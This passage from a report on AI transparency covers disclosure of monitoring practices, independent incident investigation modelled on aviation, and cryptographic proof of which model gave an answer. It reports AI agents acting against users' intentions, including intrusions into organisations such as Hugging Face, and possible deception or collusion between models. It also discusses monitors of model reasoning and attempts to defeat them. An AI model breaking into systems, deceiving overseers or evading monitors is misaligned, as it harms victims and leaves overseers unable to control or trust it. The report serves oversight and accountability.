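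A detailed description of a company's monitoring could help someone get past it, so Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. The public might learn that a company monitors its models' written reasoning and has hired people to defeat the monitor, while only an assessor would learn which attempts succeeded. This addresses the security problem well, but outsiders still have to rely on trust, because the summary "we monitor our models' reasoning" could describe either a good monitor or a bad one.

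Safety claims are easier to check when they include numbers. If a company states that experts review 90% of the changes to its training process, an assessor can later check the records, and a former employee can dispute the figure. A claim of "robust human oversight" is too vague for either of them to check. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that disclosures create a record that people can use to judge later claims.

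Disclosure might also speed up a race, particularly if rivals can see how much computing power a company uses for internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing simplified figures that still show whether progress is accelerating, or giving the details only to regulators or third parties under confidentiality agreements. A company could also briefly hold back information about a new model family.

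These measures reduce the danger but can't remove it, because acceleration is what a nervous rival wants to know about. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities made a close and decisive race more dangerous. This supports more caution about publishing capability figures than about describing safeguards, which rivals can copy without getting closer to winning. The race is therefore a weaker reason for a company to keep its safety practices private than to keep its research plans private.

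Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully protect a company's reputation. If a regulator learns that models are changing production code with hardly any human review, the regulator may object. They argue that the company is better off discovering the problem before it causes an incident, but a company that agrees may still prefer to discover it without the regulator finding out.

### Independent investigation of incidents

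After an incident, outsiders need to know what caused it and whether the company has fixed the cause. The company has the best evidence, but it also has a strong interest in reassuring them. In July 2026, METR therefore called on AI companies to record incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Its Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

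The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish first what the models did and which safeguards were on. They would also examine how the models' reasoning changed during the incident, whether the models deceived anyone or cooperated with one another, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause. They might ask whether a particular period of training had rewarded similar behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would address that or only the latest symptom.

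To investigate a model's behaviour, outside investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

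The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues could explain what the agents were trying to do. But they couldn't run the internal prototype or look into earlier incidents in training, so they could say much less about why OpenAI's training had produced models that would do it. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of whether its changes dealt with that cause.

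Aviation is a useful model because it has handled the same conflict between openness and confidentiality for decades. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates airlines and manufacturers. The board can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the companies. A manufacturer may send engineers to help because it knows the aircraft best, but the board determines the probable cause and publishes it.

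The board also publishes conclusions based on evidence it keeps private. American law forbids it to release cockpit sound recordings, but it can publish the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. The same law bars people from using the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to obstruct an investigation. An investigator of AI incidents could likewise publish the parts of a model's reasoning that explain an incident and withhold those that would help someone repeat it.

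Several features of aviation would be hard to copy. An airline can't hide a crash, whereas two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed anything. Aviation investigators can require evidence by law, while METR had to negotiate which dates and questions its investigation covered. An AI version of the board would therefore need mandatory reporting, a duty to keep logs and the power to demand them.

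AI investigators would have an important advantage over crash investigators because they can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. Anthropic gave a reassuring account of a model that had stopped once it realised its target was real, but the company's later re-runs undercut that account. A standing investigator with access to the model could have repeated the episode before anyone was reassured by it.

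### Proving which model gave an answer

All of these methods require outsiders to trust somebody. Cryptography can replace that trust with mathematics, but only for very precise claims. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Some cryptocurrencies already use them to confirm that a payment is valid without showing who paid whom.

Anthropic's FlashProve applies cryptographic proof to AI models and can show which model produced an answer. Such a proof generally takes three steps. First, the company publishes a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, but changing even one weight would change it. When the model answers a question, the company produces a proof that the weights behind that code give that answer to that question. Anyone with the right software can then check the proof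 against the code without seeing the weights. Producing proofs for a large model has traditionally taken far more computing power than producing the answers, which has been the main obstacle to using them widely.

Such proofs could close a gap in auditing. An assessor may spend months testing one version of a model while the company serves customers another, through deceit or an ordinary update. If the assessor's report includes the code of the version it tested, a customer can check whether an answer came from that version. The proof would also show when an audit is out of date, because answers from an updated model would no longer match.

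The proof doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that gives dangerous advice has a code just as valid as one that refuses, so someone still has to test both. The public also can't learn much about internal use this way, because a company would have to produce proofs for answers that nobody outside sees.

A proof about the weights alone also doesn't cover the rest of the system, such as its filters. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's contractors used models without the usual filters. If the weights were the same as in the public products, the proofs would have matched despite the missing protections.
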